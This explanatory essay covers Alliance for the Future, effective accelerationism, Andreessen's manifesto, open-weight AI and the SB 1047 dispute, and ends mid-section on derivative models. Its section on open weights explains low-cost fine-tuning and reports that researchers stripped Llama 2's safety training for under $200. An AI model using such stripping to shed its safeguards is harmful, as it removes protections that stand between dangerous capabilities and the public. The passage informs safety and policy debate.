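# Alliance for the Future, effective accelerationism and the defence of open-weight AI

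## Effective accelerationism, techno-optimism and open-weight models before 2024

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) is a small Washington nonprofit, launched in March 2024, that opposes AI safety regulation. Its board includes Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose followers want to speed up technological and economic growth, especially AI. AFTF has also quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose October 2023 manifesto set out techno-optimism, the view that technology and markets are the main source of human progress and that slowing them does harm. It has defended open-weight models, which are AI systems that anyone can download and run. All of these ideas predate AFTF.

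### How e/acc began

E/acc grew out of late-night conversation. In The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay of early 2024, Nadia Asparouhova describes a handful of pseudonymous Twitter users, many of them frustrated engineers at large technology companies, who met in the site's live audio rooms early in the Covid pandemic. One went by Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. Another was bayeslord. Beff recalled in a March 2023 conversation, transcribed as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), that the group had bonded over "ripping on" AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns. The name e/acc is a jab at it. ("Pmarca", in the title of that conversation, is Andreessen's Twitter handle.)

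Beff announced the movement in May 2022, in a tweet he later admitted was partly a joke. But he was serious in his complaint that engineers who worked on powerful technology had come to feel ashamed of it, and he wanted an ideology in which they were the heroes. Several well-known people took an interest, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator. Some sympathisers added "e/acc" to their display names.

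In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Verdon, which few people had known, according to Fortune (2023). Verdon had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, a company developing a new kind of AI chip. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) puts its seed funding at about $14 million. Later that month he explained his views at length under his own name in an interview of more than two hours with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He complained in the interview that the exposure gave powerful people a way to put pressure on him. Bayeslord stayed anonymous.

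### The physics and the programme

The founders' philosophy starts from physics. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set it out in July 2022 in a list of bullet points, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They begin with work by the physicist Jeremy England on how matter driven by an outside source of energy can arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. From this they conclude that futures in which matter captures more usable energy, and turns it into more entropy, are exponentially more probable. They describe life as one such arrangement and evolution as a special case of the process. Intelligence, in their account, is a faster version because it finds new resources within a lifetime. They see companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, so they regard capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. E/acc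 "aims to follow the 'will of the universe'" by helping this process along.

The founders draw on real physics, but it supports less than they claim. The relevant theorem applies to a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T. If the system follows a particular path and gives off heat Q, that path is exp(Q/kT) times as probable as the same path run backwards, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Because the theorem only compares a path with its own reversal, it does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they use, and extending it from molecules to markets is an analogy. An old objection is that a probable future need not be a good one, since some growth, such as cancer, is harmful. Verdon answered on the Lex Fridman Podcast that conscious life is precious and must expand to survive, "grow or die". That is a value judgement and a forecast, and it doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

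A second argument in the *Notes* bears more directly on policy. It rests on Fisher's theorem in genetics, under which selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members vary more in fitness. The founders argue that regulation reduces variety because officials, relying on poor information and crude models of a chaotic system, impose one answer where many experiments should compete. Many free-market economists accept much of this without any cosmic thesis. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, dismissed both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's old impulses. That seems too hasty an account of what the founders believed, but the policies can fairly be judged separately from the physics.

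Those policies consisted mostly of opposition to proposed restrictions on AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to the US Senate that a government agency should license the most capable models. Supporters of e/acc saw the pause as lost progress and licensing as regulatory capture, in which established firms help write requirements that their smaller rivals cannot meet. Verdon told Fridman that he wanted "separation of AI and state", and that his great fear was a government-backed cartel with sole access to the technology.

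Verdon accepted some safeguards. He said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does, and that this would make sellers want reliable products. Fridman read him four proposals from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers. Verdon thought reserving a fixed third of research budgets for safety was arbitrary, and expected independent auditors to appear because customers would want them. He did not directly answer the proposal most relevant to later fights over legislation, which would require companies to adopt safety measures once a model shows dangerous capabilities.

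He also told Fridman that the way to change the world was to build companies rather than pressure politicians or create nonprofits. AFTF, a nonprofit set up to influence policymakers, launched within three months of the interview.

### The charge of indifference to extinction

Critics often say that e/acc would not mind if AI replaced humanity, and they can cite the founders' *Notes*, which say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". The *Notes* also say that Beff and others consider themselves post-humanists, who expect consciousness to move to non-biological forms in order to reach the stars. The founders compare attachment to the human form with the belief that the sun goes round the earth, and argue that humans would never have appeared if every species had feared its own evolutionary offshoots.

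Verdon sounded different in conversation. He told Fridman that the most likely future was one in which people augment themselves with AI and live alongside wholly non-biological systems. Fridman raised the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon replied that people do the selecting by running the AIs they find useful, much as they turned wolves into dogs. According to The New Atlantis, both founders had repeatedly said that they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare.

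Verdon did not want human extinction, and the prospect troubled him. But he lacked a reason to think that selection would keep favouring humanity. His dog-breeding argument holds only while humans are the customers and can switch the product off, and Hendrycks worries about what happens when that stops being true. Verdon also declined to give any probability of catastrophe, arguing that civilisation is too chaotic to forecast. Yet in the same part of the interview he judged a tyranny built on concentrated AI much more likely than the scenarios his opponents feared. His objection to forecasting seems to apply to that judgement too.

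### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen (2023) argued for similar policies on more familiar grounds in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October on the site of his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The manifesto is a long series of short declarations, most of which start with "We believe".

Andreessen's economic argument is that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, so he considers technology the only lasting source. He argues that markets are the best way to organise it because, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among buyers and sellers, and no central planner can gather it. He also argues that most of the benefit reaches the public, citing William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep about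 2 per cent of the value they create. He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", after the philosopher Nick Land. He explicitly calls for "accelerationism", which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development.

Andreessen describes AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so he believes any slowing of AI will cost lives. He calls the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". That claim depends on the assumption that faster development causes no comparable deaths, which Andreessen doesn't argue for here.

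Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He lists "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and the Precautionary Principle, which he blames for holding back nuclear power, along with central planning, monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture. He insists that techno-optimism is a material philosophy, not a political one, and that its adherents are not utopians. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disputed both claims the next day, and the list of enemies makes the objection understandable. The columnist Ezra Klein, whom Fortune quotes as a critic of e/acc, thought that such contempt for much of society would turn people against growth.

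The manifesto ends with a list of more than fifty "patron saints of techno-optimism", whose work Andreessen recommends in place of footnotes. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first because the list is alphabetical and their names begin with a symbol. The list also includes Land, Hayek, Adam Smith and Andy Warhol. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* presents the manifesto as a formal statement of what e/acc accounts already believed. That is about right for regulation and markets, but not for the human future. Andreessen wants 50 billion people or more, says the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is", and expects humans to stay the masters of their technology. A reader could agree with all of that and still find the e/acc founders' post-humanism repellent.

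### What it means to release a model

The manifesto contains nothing specific about open-weight models, but Andreessen had argued in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers.

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through dozens of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, came in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. The largest took about 1.7 million hours of processor time to train. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

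A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model, refuse requests, ban users and fix faults. A developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up these powers, because each copy runs without any contact with the developer. Meta had already lost control of the first Llama's weights in early 2023. It sent them only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly within about a week, and copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown notices.

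People who have the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, costs a tiny fraction of the original run. One popular method leaves each original table of weights, W, unchanged and learns a correction, so that the model uses W + BA, where B and A are long, thin tables. In the largest Llama 2, a square table with 8,192 rows holds about 67 million numbers, while a typical correction to it might need 131,000. A hospital could use this method to adapt a model to its own records without sending them to anyone. But a model's refusals of dangerous requests also come largely from fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can remove them. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in October 2023 that they had undone the safety training of the 13-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities.

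Meta called Llama 2 "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, disagreed, because that definition lets anyone use the work for any purpose. Meta's licence required separate permission for companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out, barred everyone from using the model's output to improve a competing language model, and banned various uses in an attached policy. Meta also did not publish the training data. "Open-weight" is the more exact term, although Verdon, Andreessen and most people in these arguments used "open source" for both open-weight and open-source models.

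E/acc's support for open release followed almost directly from its fear of concentrated power. Verdon told Fridman that no single company can dominate the market if freely available models trail the leaders by only a little. He also thought research goes better when more people are searching, and wanted "every grad student, every kid in their mom's basement" to take part, since some of them might make discoveries in AI safety. He objected to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which he took to mean that hobbyists would have to register their processors with the government. The order was much narrower. It imposed reporting duties on developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters, and asked for a study of open weights. Techno-optimists could add Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered among many people. Some of them also had money at stake,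 since a16z led an investment round in the French open-weight developer Mistral in December 2023.

People can oppose unrestricted release because they fear human misuse, even if they don't believe in a rogue AI. Once someone has stripped out its refusals, a model could give a moderately skilled person real help in making a pathogen. Verdon's market would not prevent this, because the attacker wants the product that careful customers would reject, and the victims never bought anything. His liability rule would apply to whoever deploys the model, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Giving everyone else the same model helps where defence is quick, as it sometimes is with software, but making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than copying a file. It would not help much if most developers were careful, because a single release is enough and no one can withdraw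 it once the danger is discovered.

Defenders of open weights answered that the models of 2023 added little to what a search engine could find, and that people could also trick or steal closed models. The first reply was sound for Llama 2 but doesn't apply to later, more capable models, which were always the critics' main concern. The critics faced a difficulty too, because restricting release means letting somebody decide who may hold the most powerful systems, which is what Verdon feared most. Anyone making that decision has to do so before the developer releases the weights and loses control of them, and California's SB 1047, proposed in 2024, would have placed its duties on developers.

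## The launch in March 2024 and the question of the e/acc label

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) launched in March 2024, a month after California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, but its founders were focused mainly on federal policy. They announced the group in an article on X. Brian Chau, its first executive director, also published the founding manifesto in his newsletter, *From the New World*. "We have banded together to oppose the escalating panic around AI," the group wrote in the manifesto.

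### The people and the legal form

Chau had a background in pure mathematics and had worked as a machine-learning engineer before he took up writing and podcasting. The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, lists him among its authors as AFTF's director. Alliance for the Future's *About Us* lists Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and consultant who runs an AI startup that has kept its work secret, as chairman of the board. The other board members are Verdon and Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America and is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. AFTF introduces Verdon as a founder of e/acc before it mentions his company, Extropic, so it was open about the connection. The same page also lists an intellectual property lawyer and a former senior aide in the House of Representatives.

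AFTF is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation under the American tax code. It can lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, and can support candidates as long as that isn't its main activity. A 501(c)(3) charity can lobby only within limits and cannot back candidates, but it can offer donors a tax deduction. Donors to a 501(c)(4) get no deduction, as ProPublica's *American Federation For Children Inc* notes of another group in that category. Some campaigns set up one of each. *Announcing Humans in Control* explains that the grassroots AI group's 501(c)(4) arm pays for the candidate-facing work that its charitable arm cannot legally fund.

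Such a group must file a public yearly return, Form 990, showing its income and spending, though very small groups can file a much shorter version. It does not have to publish its donors' names, and since 2020 it has not had to send them to the tax authorities either. Lobbying and some election spending require extra disclosure. AFTF appears as a client in the federal lobbying register from February 2025, but filings there mostly cover the issues lobbied on and the money paid to lobbyists, and seldom show where a client got its money.

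No known public record shows who funded AFTF or shows a payment from Andreessen or a16z. The lack of a record is weak evidence either way, because the law allows such gifts to stay private. A16z had an obvious interest in AFTF's success, but many groups argue for policies that benefit a rich company without receiving money from it.

AFTF drew attention to its opponents' funding, describing them as "well-funded activists" with billions of dollars behind them and connections in several capitals. The complaint had some basis. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) recounts how Politico's Brendan Bordelon found that the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, had influenced President Biden's executive order on AI, and traced RAND's ties to a network backed by technology money. Bordelon could do this because some of the funding was traceable, but nobody could have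 traced AFTF's funding from public documents.

### What AFTF shared with Andreessen and e/acc

AFTF started from economic stagnation, which it called "the root cause of our greatest national problems". By these it meant the loss of the American dream and a spiteful politics in which people assume that one group can gain only at another's expense. It argued that AI would reverse this by making the economy grow again. Andreessen also treats growth as the cure, and AFTF quoted his description of technology as "the glory of human ambition and achievement". The investor Peter Thiel and the economist Tyler Cowen had already argued for the stagnation thesis by 2011. The premise is respectable, since American productivity growth did slow after the early 1970s, apart from a revival around the turn of the century. The claim that stagnation is the root cause of national problems is much harder to defend.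 Congress, for example, grew steadily more polarised during the late-1990s boom, and AFTF gave no figures that would settle the matter.

The manifesto also quotes Thiel, who warns against the idea that technology "has a momentum or will of its own" and will bring freedom by itself. E/acc's founders came close to believing this. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes their claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". AFTF was asking for donations to defend AI, so it had to assume that someone could stop it. It said its opponents could "strangle AI in its crib", and pointed to nuclear power as a technology that regulators had already crippled. AFTF used Thiel's line to explain why libertarians should go to Washington, although it comes from a 2009 essay in which he urged them to escape from politics altogether.

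AFTF's most distinctive argument was that AI is "a process, not an object". It meant that AI is a set of statistical methods, closer to equations or a programming language than to oil or shovels, and that companies in every sector will use it. Regulating AI, in AFTF's view, would be like regulating statistics. The manifesto borrows a comparison from James Pethokoukis, a free-market policy writer, between a government department for AI and a department for managing the whole economy. Chau told Politico that he preferred the term "machine learning", and worried that politicians with ChatGPT in mind would write rules that also restricted more mundane uses such as logistics.

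Andreessen had described AI in similar terms, as mathematics and software code, in his June 2023 essay. He did so again two years later, when he discussed e/acc's thermodynamic roots and AI "as code" with the podcaster James Ellis (Andreessen and Ellis (2025), in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*). The description is useful to opponents of regulation because it makes a rule about AI look like a rule about thought, or at least arithmetic.

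Chau's worry was reasonable. The European Commission's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, listed "statistical approaches" among the techniques it covered, which could have included much ordinary data analysis. But the argument proves less than AFTF wanted. Training is a process, but it produces a particular file, made by a particular company at a known cost. Governments regulate drugs and explosives without regulating chemistry, which is also a process used throughout the economy. AFTF itself distinguishes programs that one engineer could write in a night from models that cost a billion dollars. A law could draw a line between them, and the serious dispute is about where to put it and what to require of developers above it.

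AFTF argued that the law should punish people who do harm with AI and leave the technology itself alone. Fraud and child pornography should be illegal whatever tools the criminal uses, it said, and nobody jails the inventors of C++ because a hacker wrote a program in it. Chau told Politico that he thought it wrong to burden the great majority of innocent users in order to reach a few bad ones, but that he would support, or at least not oppose, a new law that targeted bad actors and barely affected anyone else. A year later, in its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), the group told the federal government that the car industry might never have developed if it had been liable for every drunk driver and bank robber.

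AFTF claimed that societies have "always" handled technology this way, which is false. Governments ban drunk driving, but they also license drivers and set safety standards for cars before any crash occurs. The manifesto notes that the transmitter in a phone is little different from one on a remote bomb, but American law requires manufacturers to get phone transmitters approved before selling them. These examples show that governments have used both approaches, not that AI models need similar treatment. AFTF's founding text does not include Verdon's proposal on liability.

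AFTF, Andreessen and e/acc took very similar positions on regulatory capture. AFTF opposed new agencies and licensing schemes that "lock out competitors", and said it spoke for ordinary users and startup founders against a few well-connected elites. Andreessen had included regulatory capture in his list of enemies. In a March 2023 conversation transcribed by diyhpl.us, an e/acc founder complained of people who would give control of the economy to "a few hall monitors". AFTF did allow for some rules, and asked for "regulation with a scalpel, not a hammer", though its manifesto is vague about which rules it would accept.

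The national security argument had much less to do with e/acc, whose founders wrote about civilisation and the universe but little about the United States. AFTF warned that America is never more than a decade from losing its technological lead, and that limits on "dual-use" models, those with both civilian and military uses, would cost American lives. Andreessen's manifesto also argues briefly that military strength comes from technological strength. AFTF went much further in its 2025 filing. It described cheap drones in Ukraine, calculated that China has over four times America's population and eight times as many engineers, and recalled how Japan, after two centuries of near isolation, could not resist the American fleet that arrived in 1853.

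The Japanese example resembles e/acc's argument from selection, but it is about nations rather than organisms, with those that adopt a technology overwhelming those that refuse it. This is a fair point about military power. The manifesto's claim that America won the Second World War and the cold war by "accelerating these technologies, not restricting them" is only partly right. The atomic bomb came from a secret government programme, Congress made nuclear technology a state monopoly in 1946, and the United States kept advanced equipment from the Soviet Union throughout the cold war. AFTF also wanted officials to use AI for cyberdefence and to approve infrastructure more quickly.

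AFTF called AI "the free speech issue of the decade" soon after a controversy over Google's Gemini model. In February 2024 Google had suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced racially diverse images of Nazi-era German soldiers. The manifesto quotes a Pirate Wires report in which an unnamed insider said his team spent about half its engineering hours on diversity. AFTF then blames the government, because Google's technical paper on Gemini mentioned Biden's executive order. But in the sentence AFTF quotes, Google was explaining how it had chosen outside experts to test the model. The order does contain provisions on discrimination, and Google may have had them in mind, but that sentence doesn't show that federal policy caused the pictures.

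The broader worry, which doesn't depend on Gemini, is that if people increasingly get information through AI models, whoever decides what the models may say will have more influence than any social media moderator. Andreessen had argued this at length in June 2023. AFTF turned the argument into a programme for Washington: protecting the open development of rival models, stopping officials from using existing laws against "heterodox" AI companies, and resisting any law that would give the executive branch censorship powers.

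### The cosmic thesis and the appeal to conservatives

AFTF's manifesto does not mention entropy, the will of the universe or post-humans, and it expresses no ambition to leave the solar system. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the e/acc founders as wanting to leave because "most free energy lies outwards". AFTF also drew selectively on Andreessen, taking a sentence that praises human achievement and leaving out his line about the "techno-capital machine" and Nick Land. The hosts of Chicago Booth's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* singled out that line when they discussed his manifesto in 2025.

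AFTF also left out e/acc's reply to fears of extinction. Verdon had at least argued with Hendrycks's claim that selection would favour machines. In its manifesto, AFTF calls people with such fears "techno-nihilists", likens them to past opponents of vaccines and electricity, and takes its examples of harm from ordinary crime. In the 2025 filing, it dismissed uncontrollable AI as a scenario without evidence and accused safety researchers of running "rigged experiments". Past scares about technology are a reason for caution about new scares, but they cannot show that every such fear is mistaken, and AFTF offered little other argument.

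AFTF replaced the cosmology with a section on work, addressed to conservatives. It said that many of them believe automation destroyed the physical jobs of "red America" and replaced them with soul-destroying office work. AFTF conceded that the past twenty years looked like that, but argued that the factory jobs conservatives miss were products of new technology and had replaced mining work that was deadlier and badly paid. It added that the single-income family of the 1950s depended on cheap house-building and the car. AFTF argued that language models would return to the older pattern by taking over tax filing, compliance paperwork and call centres, leaving a future that is "more vitally human". At one point the text switches from "we" to "I would urge all conservatives", which suggests that a single author, probably Chau, wrote at least this part.

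The argument is ingenious but rather thin. AFTF called the last two decades an anomaly without explaining why AI should follow the longer trend and not the recent one. A call-centre job also isn't busywork to someone who lives on the wages. Still, the reassurance about the 1950s family shows that AFTF wanted to reach religious conservatives, since e/acc enthusiasts didn't need it. E/acc's arguments from thermodynamics would probably have put those conservatives off. Chau did not want the cause confined to the right, and told Politico that politicians of either party could agree on AI's practical benefits to their constituents.

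### Chau's answer to Politico

About a week after the launch, Politico's *Digital Future Daily* newsletter interviewed Chau. The interviewer said an acquaintance had described AFTF as "an effective accelerationist nonprofit", and asked whether Chau agreed. Chau replied that e/acc was more than a set of policies, since its followers "have positions on the meaning of life" and on humanity at the grandest scale. He considered himself a practical person and AFTF a practical organisation. He said he found e/acc interesting and had nothing against it, but that its scope was much larger than AFTF's.

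Chau declined the label but did not disown the movement. He named no policy on which he and e/acc disagreed, and described the difference as one of breadth. The documents support that description. Neither the manifesto nor the 2025 filing has a cosmic thesis, even though the filing's first heading is a call for the United States to "accelerate" AI. The one known statement that Metzger signed for AFTF is a 2025 letter urging the Senate to keep federal preemption of state AI laws in a budget bill. It is conventional lobbying about clarity and competition. AFTF's leaders could have concealed a shared creed to look respectable, but nothing public indicates that they did.

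Verdon's board seat is the best evidence for the e/acc label. He was one of three board members, and a nonprofit's board normally oversees its money and can replace its director. Chau and Metzger must have known that his name would attract attention, since Forbes had identified him only three months before. Politico pointed out that no other AI nonprofit in Washington had Based Beff Jezos on its board. The seat shows that a founder of e/acc was willing to take legal responsibility for AFTF and that AFTF was glad to have him, but not how much he did there. Verdon seems to have said nothing publicly about AFTF, and its website carries his biography but no statement from him. Askonas, who had an equal vote, came from conservative policy circles, so his seat would be equally good grounds for calling AFTF a conservative group.

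The AI policy newsletter Transformer described AFTF as "closely linked" to e/acc in *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*, a report mostly about Chau's statements on race and sex. Its evidence for the link was Verdon's place on the board, so the description adds a judgement but no new fact. The description is fair if it refers to people. Transformer also reported that Verdon had said he was indifferent to human extinction. That is hard to reconcile with what he told Fridman, and in any case it would be evidence of Verdon's views, not of AFTF's programme.

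Online, Chau called opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, and his profile carried the tag "e/" followed by an American flag, an obvious play on the "e/acc" that sympathisers use in theirs. *AI 2027*, a post in his newsletter From the New World about a forecast in which AI might wipe out humanity by 2030, attacked "AI Doomers" and called the scenario "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality". Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* identifies "decels" and "doomers" as the movement's names for anyone who questions it.

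That makes it likely that Chau spent time among e/acc's followers and enjoyed their jokes. It is weak evidence that he shared their beliefs, because the words had spread well beyond the movement. Even 404 Media, which is critical of e/acc, put "Decel President" in a headline about Donald Trump. The tag is stronger evidence, since someone who wanted nothing to do with e/acc would probably not have copied its format. But Chau had replaced "acc" with a flag, and the manifesto similarly based its case for faster AI on American prosperity and security instead of e/acc's own reasons.

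Shared policies are weaker evidence than any of this, because AFTF could have taken nearly all of them from others already in Washington. Pethokoukis, whom it quoted arguing against a department for AI, works at the American Enterprise Institute, an old free-market think tank. The 2025 filing's demand for "permissionless innovation" repeats the title of a 2014 book by Adam Thierer, now of the R Street Institute. Thierer, who according to Transformer had endorsed Chau, was arguing against precautionary regulation of new technologies eight years before Beff Jezos announced e/acc.

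## The defence of open-weight models and the campaign against SB 1047

In a short section of its manifesto, Alliance for the Future (AFTF) argues that open source is vital, using Meta's Llama 2 as its example. It says that a language model is expensive to create but cheap to reuse. AFTF puts the cost of the hardware needed to train Llama 2 at tens of millions of dollars, but once Meta had released the weights, other people could adapt the model without repeating the work. AFTF therefore argues that open release avoids duplicate spending and lets talented engineers take part without money or an institution behind them. It adds that public scrutiny makes security faults and unintended behaviour easier to fix. AFTF wanted funding for open-source organisations and incentives for companies to release their models, but it did not say who should pay.

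The argument about cost is sound, though the figure matches only the price of buying the machines. At about $2 an hour, the 1.7 million processor-hours used to train the largest Llama 2 model cost less than $4 million. The argument about scrutiny relies too heavily on a comparison with ordinary software. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and send users a patch, but nobody can read 70 billion weights that way, and Meta cannot make people replace a faulty copy. Outsiders can still test an open model as they like and study its internals, which is valuable for safety research.

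AFTF also wanted ideologically diverse models. It quoted Yann LeCun, who feared that a few companies on America's west coast would control the systems that hold human knowledge, and who thought AI must be diverse "for the same reason the press has to be diverse". Its manifesto calls him a "Godfather of AI" but doesn't mention that he was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Open weights help because people can retrain a model to give different answers. But most open-weight models start from a base model from one of a handful of companies, so some of the concentration LeCun feared remains.

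Chau told Politico in March 2024 that no one form of open source was much better than the others, and that any company's contribution was a gain, however open it chose to be. This put him on Meta's side in the dispute over Llama's licence. He also said experts had told him that the First Amendment would protect a model's code and data, and probably its weights, though he acknowledged that the question of weights was less settled. Even if the courts disagreed, he would oppose any law against publishing weights.

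That was a reasonable guess. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because people don't write them and can't read them, and no court had ruled on them when Chau spoke. Even if a court had accepted that weights were speech, it might still have allowed restrictions on releasing them. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for copying DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

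AFTF's most careful work on open models that spring was its reply to a late-March report on holding AI developers accountable by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms and internet policy. According to Axios' *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits* (2024), the report recommended labels describing a system's training data and limits, registries of high-risk uses and a study of liability rules, while a separate inquiry dealt with open models. AFTF's statement, which Chau published as From the New World's *Contra Kitchen Sink AI Regulation*, objected to a section that would spread accountability over every stage of development. AFTF went through the report's list of harms and concluded that nearly all of them arise from the training data or in the finished product. It argued that regulators should look at those two points and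 leave alone the small firms in between that fine-tune models, write prompts or make models run faster.

AFTF said the report contained not "a single argument" for intervening in the middle. But the report notes, in a passage AFTF quotes, that later developers may fine-tune a system in ways that "ameliorate or exacerbate dangers". Removing a model's refusals is one such change. In Washington AFTF opposed duties on the people who modify models, and in California it opposed holding the original developer responsible for their modifications.

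### Chau's case against the bill

Wiener meant SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes. Under the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model had "hazardous capabilities" if people could use it to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparably severe harm, and if this would be significantly harder without such a model. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol, follow official guidance and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer needed reasonable safeguards against critical harm. A developer who could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of these duties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's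 *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three organisations as sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which Hendrycks headed.

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Chau set out his full case against it in June in From the New World. He also argued against it in *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The dates of these pieces matter when judging them, because LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five more amended versions of the bill between 5 June and 22 August.

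Chau first objected to the bill's threshold, which in the April text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Supporters said this would affect only the largest companies. Chau replied that computing gets cheaper, so more developers can afford that many operations every year. He expected the bill to apply to at least one model within a year and to a wide range of models in about four.

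The April text also applied to any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Chau pointed out that a startup would therefore fall under the bill because it had found a more efficient method.

He was right about both, and Wiener changed both in June. Wiener removed the performance clause and added a second condition, that training must also cost more than $100 million. Timothy Lee estimated in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* that 10^26 operations cost roughly that much in mid-2024, so the condition would make little difference at first and much more as prices fell. Lee also warned that if laboratories learned to build very capable models for less than $100 million, the bill would never apply to those models.

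Chau was much less accurate about prison. A developer claiming the exemption had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, so he said the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". He also cited a legislative estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on extra imprisonment for perjury. But perjury in California requires wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so a mistaken forecast would not qualify. The April text also treated a developer who claimed the exemption through a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) does record a more plausible worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision.

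Chau's last objection was to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would collect fees from developers. He wrote that its unelected officials would have "broad powers to direct criminal liability" and could change standards at will. The Division could advise the state attorney general about violations, but only the attorney general could sue, and those suits were civil. Chau's claim about standards was stronger. Developers without an exemption had to implement all the Division's relevant guidance, and their safety protocols had to meet any further criteria it set, so its guidance would have worked much like regulation.

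### "Police powers" and the August amendments

AFTF's call to action went further than Chau's essay. According to Transformer, the call said the Division had "police powers" and warned that developers could go to jail for the "thoughtcrime" of researching AI. Transformer correctly called these claims false, since the Division could not arrest or jail anyone and AI research was not an offence under any version of the bill. Chau had also said the bill was being "fast tracked", which Wiener rejected. The bill took almost seven months to go from introduction to final passage.

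Chau did not answer Transformer's request for comment. He replied to Wiener most fully after the legislature amended the bill in August. The amendments, many of which followed suggestions from the AI company Anthropic, replaced the perjury penalty with civil liability and abolished the Division. In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, Chau conceded that the bill had "genuinely improved". But he claimed that the earlier text would have led to the arrest of researchers for publishing open-source models, which Wiener had denied, and that the new text would instead fine them "enough to bankrupt any individual or small company".

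Brookings thinks that misconceptions helped to bring about some of the amendments, so the removal of the perjury penalty doesn't prove that critics had described it correctly. It quotes the "thoughtcrime" line as the most hyperbolic version of the perjury claim. The remark about bankruptcy was wrong too. Under the final text, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August, a developer's first violation could bring a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and only if it caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Damages could be much larger, but the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training a model or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one.

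Chau also said that the legislature had eliminated the Division "in name only" by renaming it the Board of Frontier Models. The Board was still a state body, but a different one, and would have nine members, including one from the open-source community. It would approve regulations that another agency drafted, including changes to the computing thresholds. Developers would have to "consider" official guidance but would no longer have to implement all of it.

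### Who answers for a modified model

The serious dispute about open weights concerned derivative models. The April text defined these as modified or unmodified copies of a model, or combinations of a model with other software. It required developers to take reasonable steps to stop people from causing critical harm with derivatives as well as the original.

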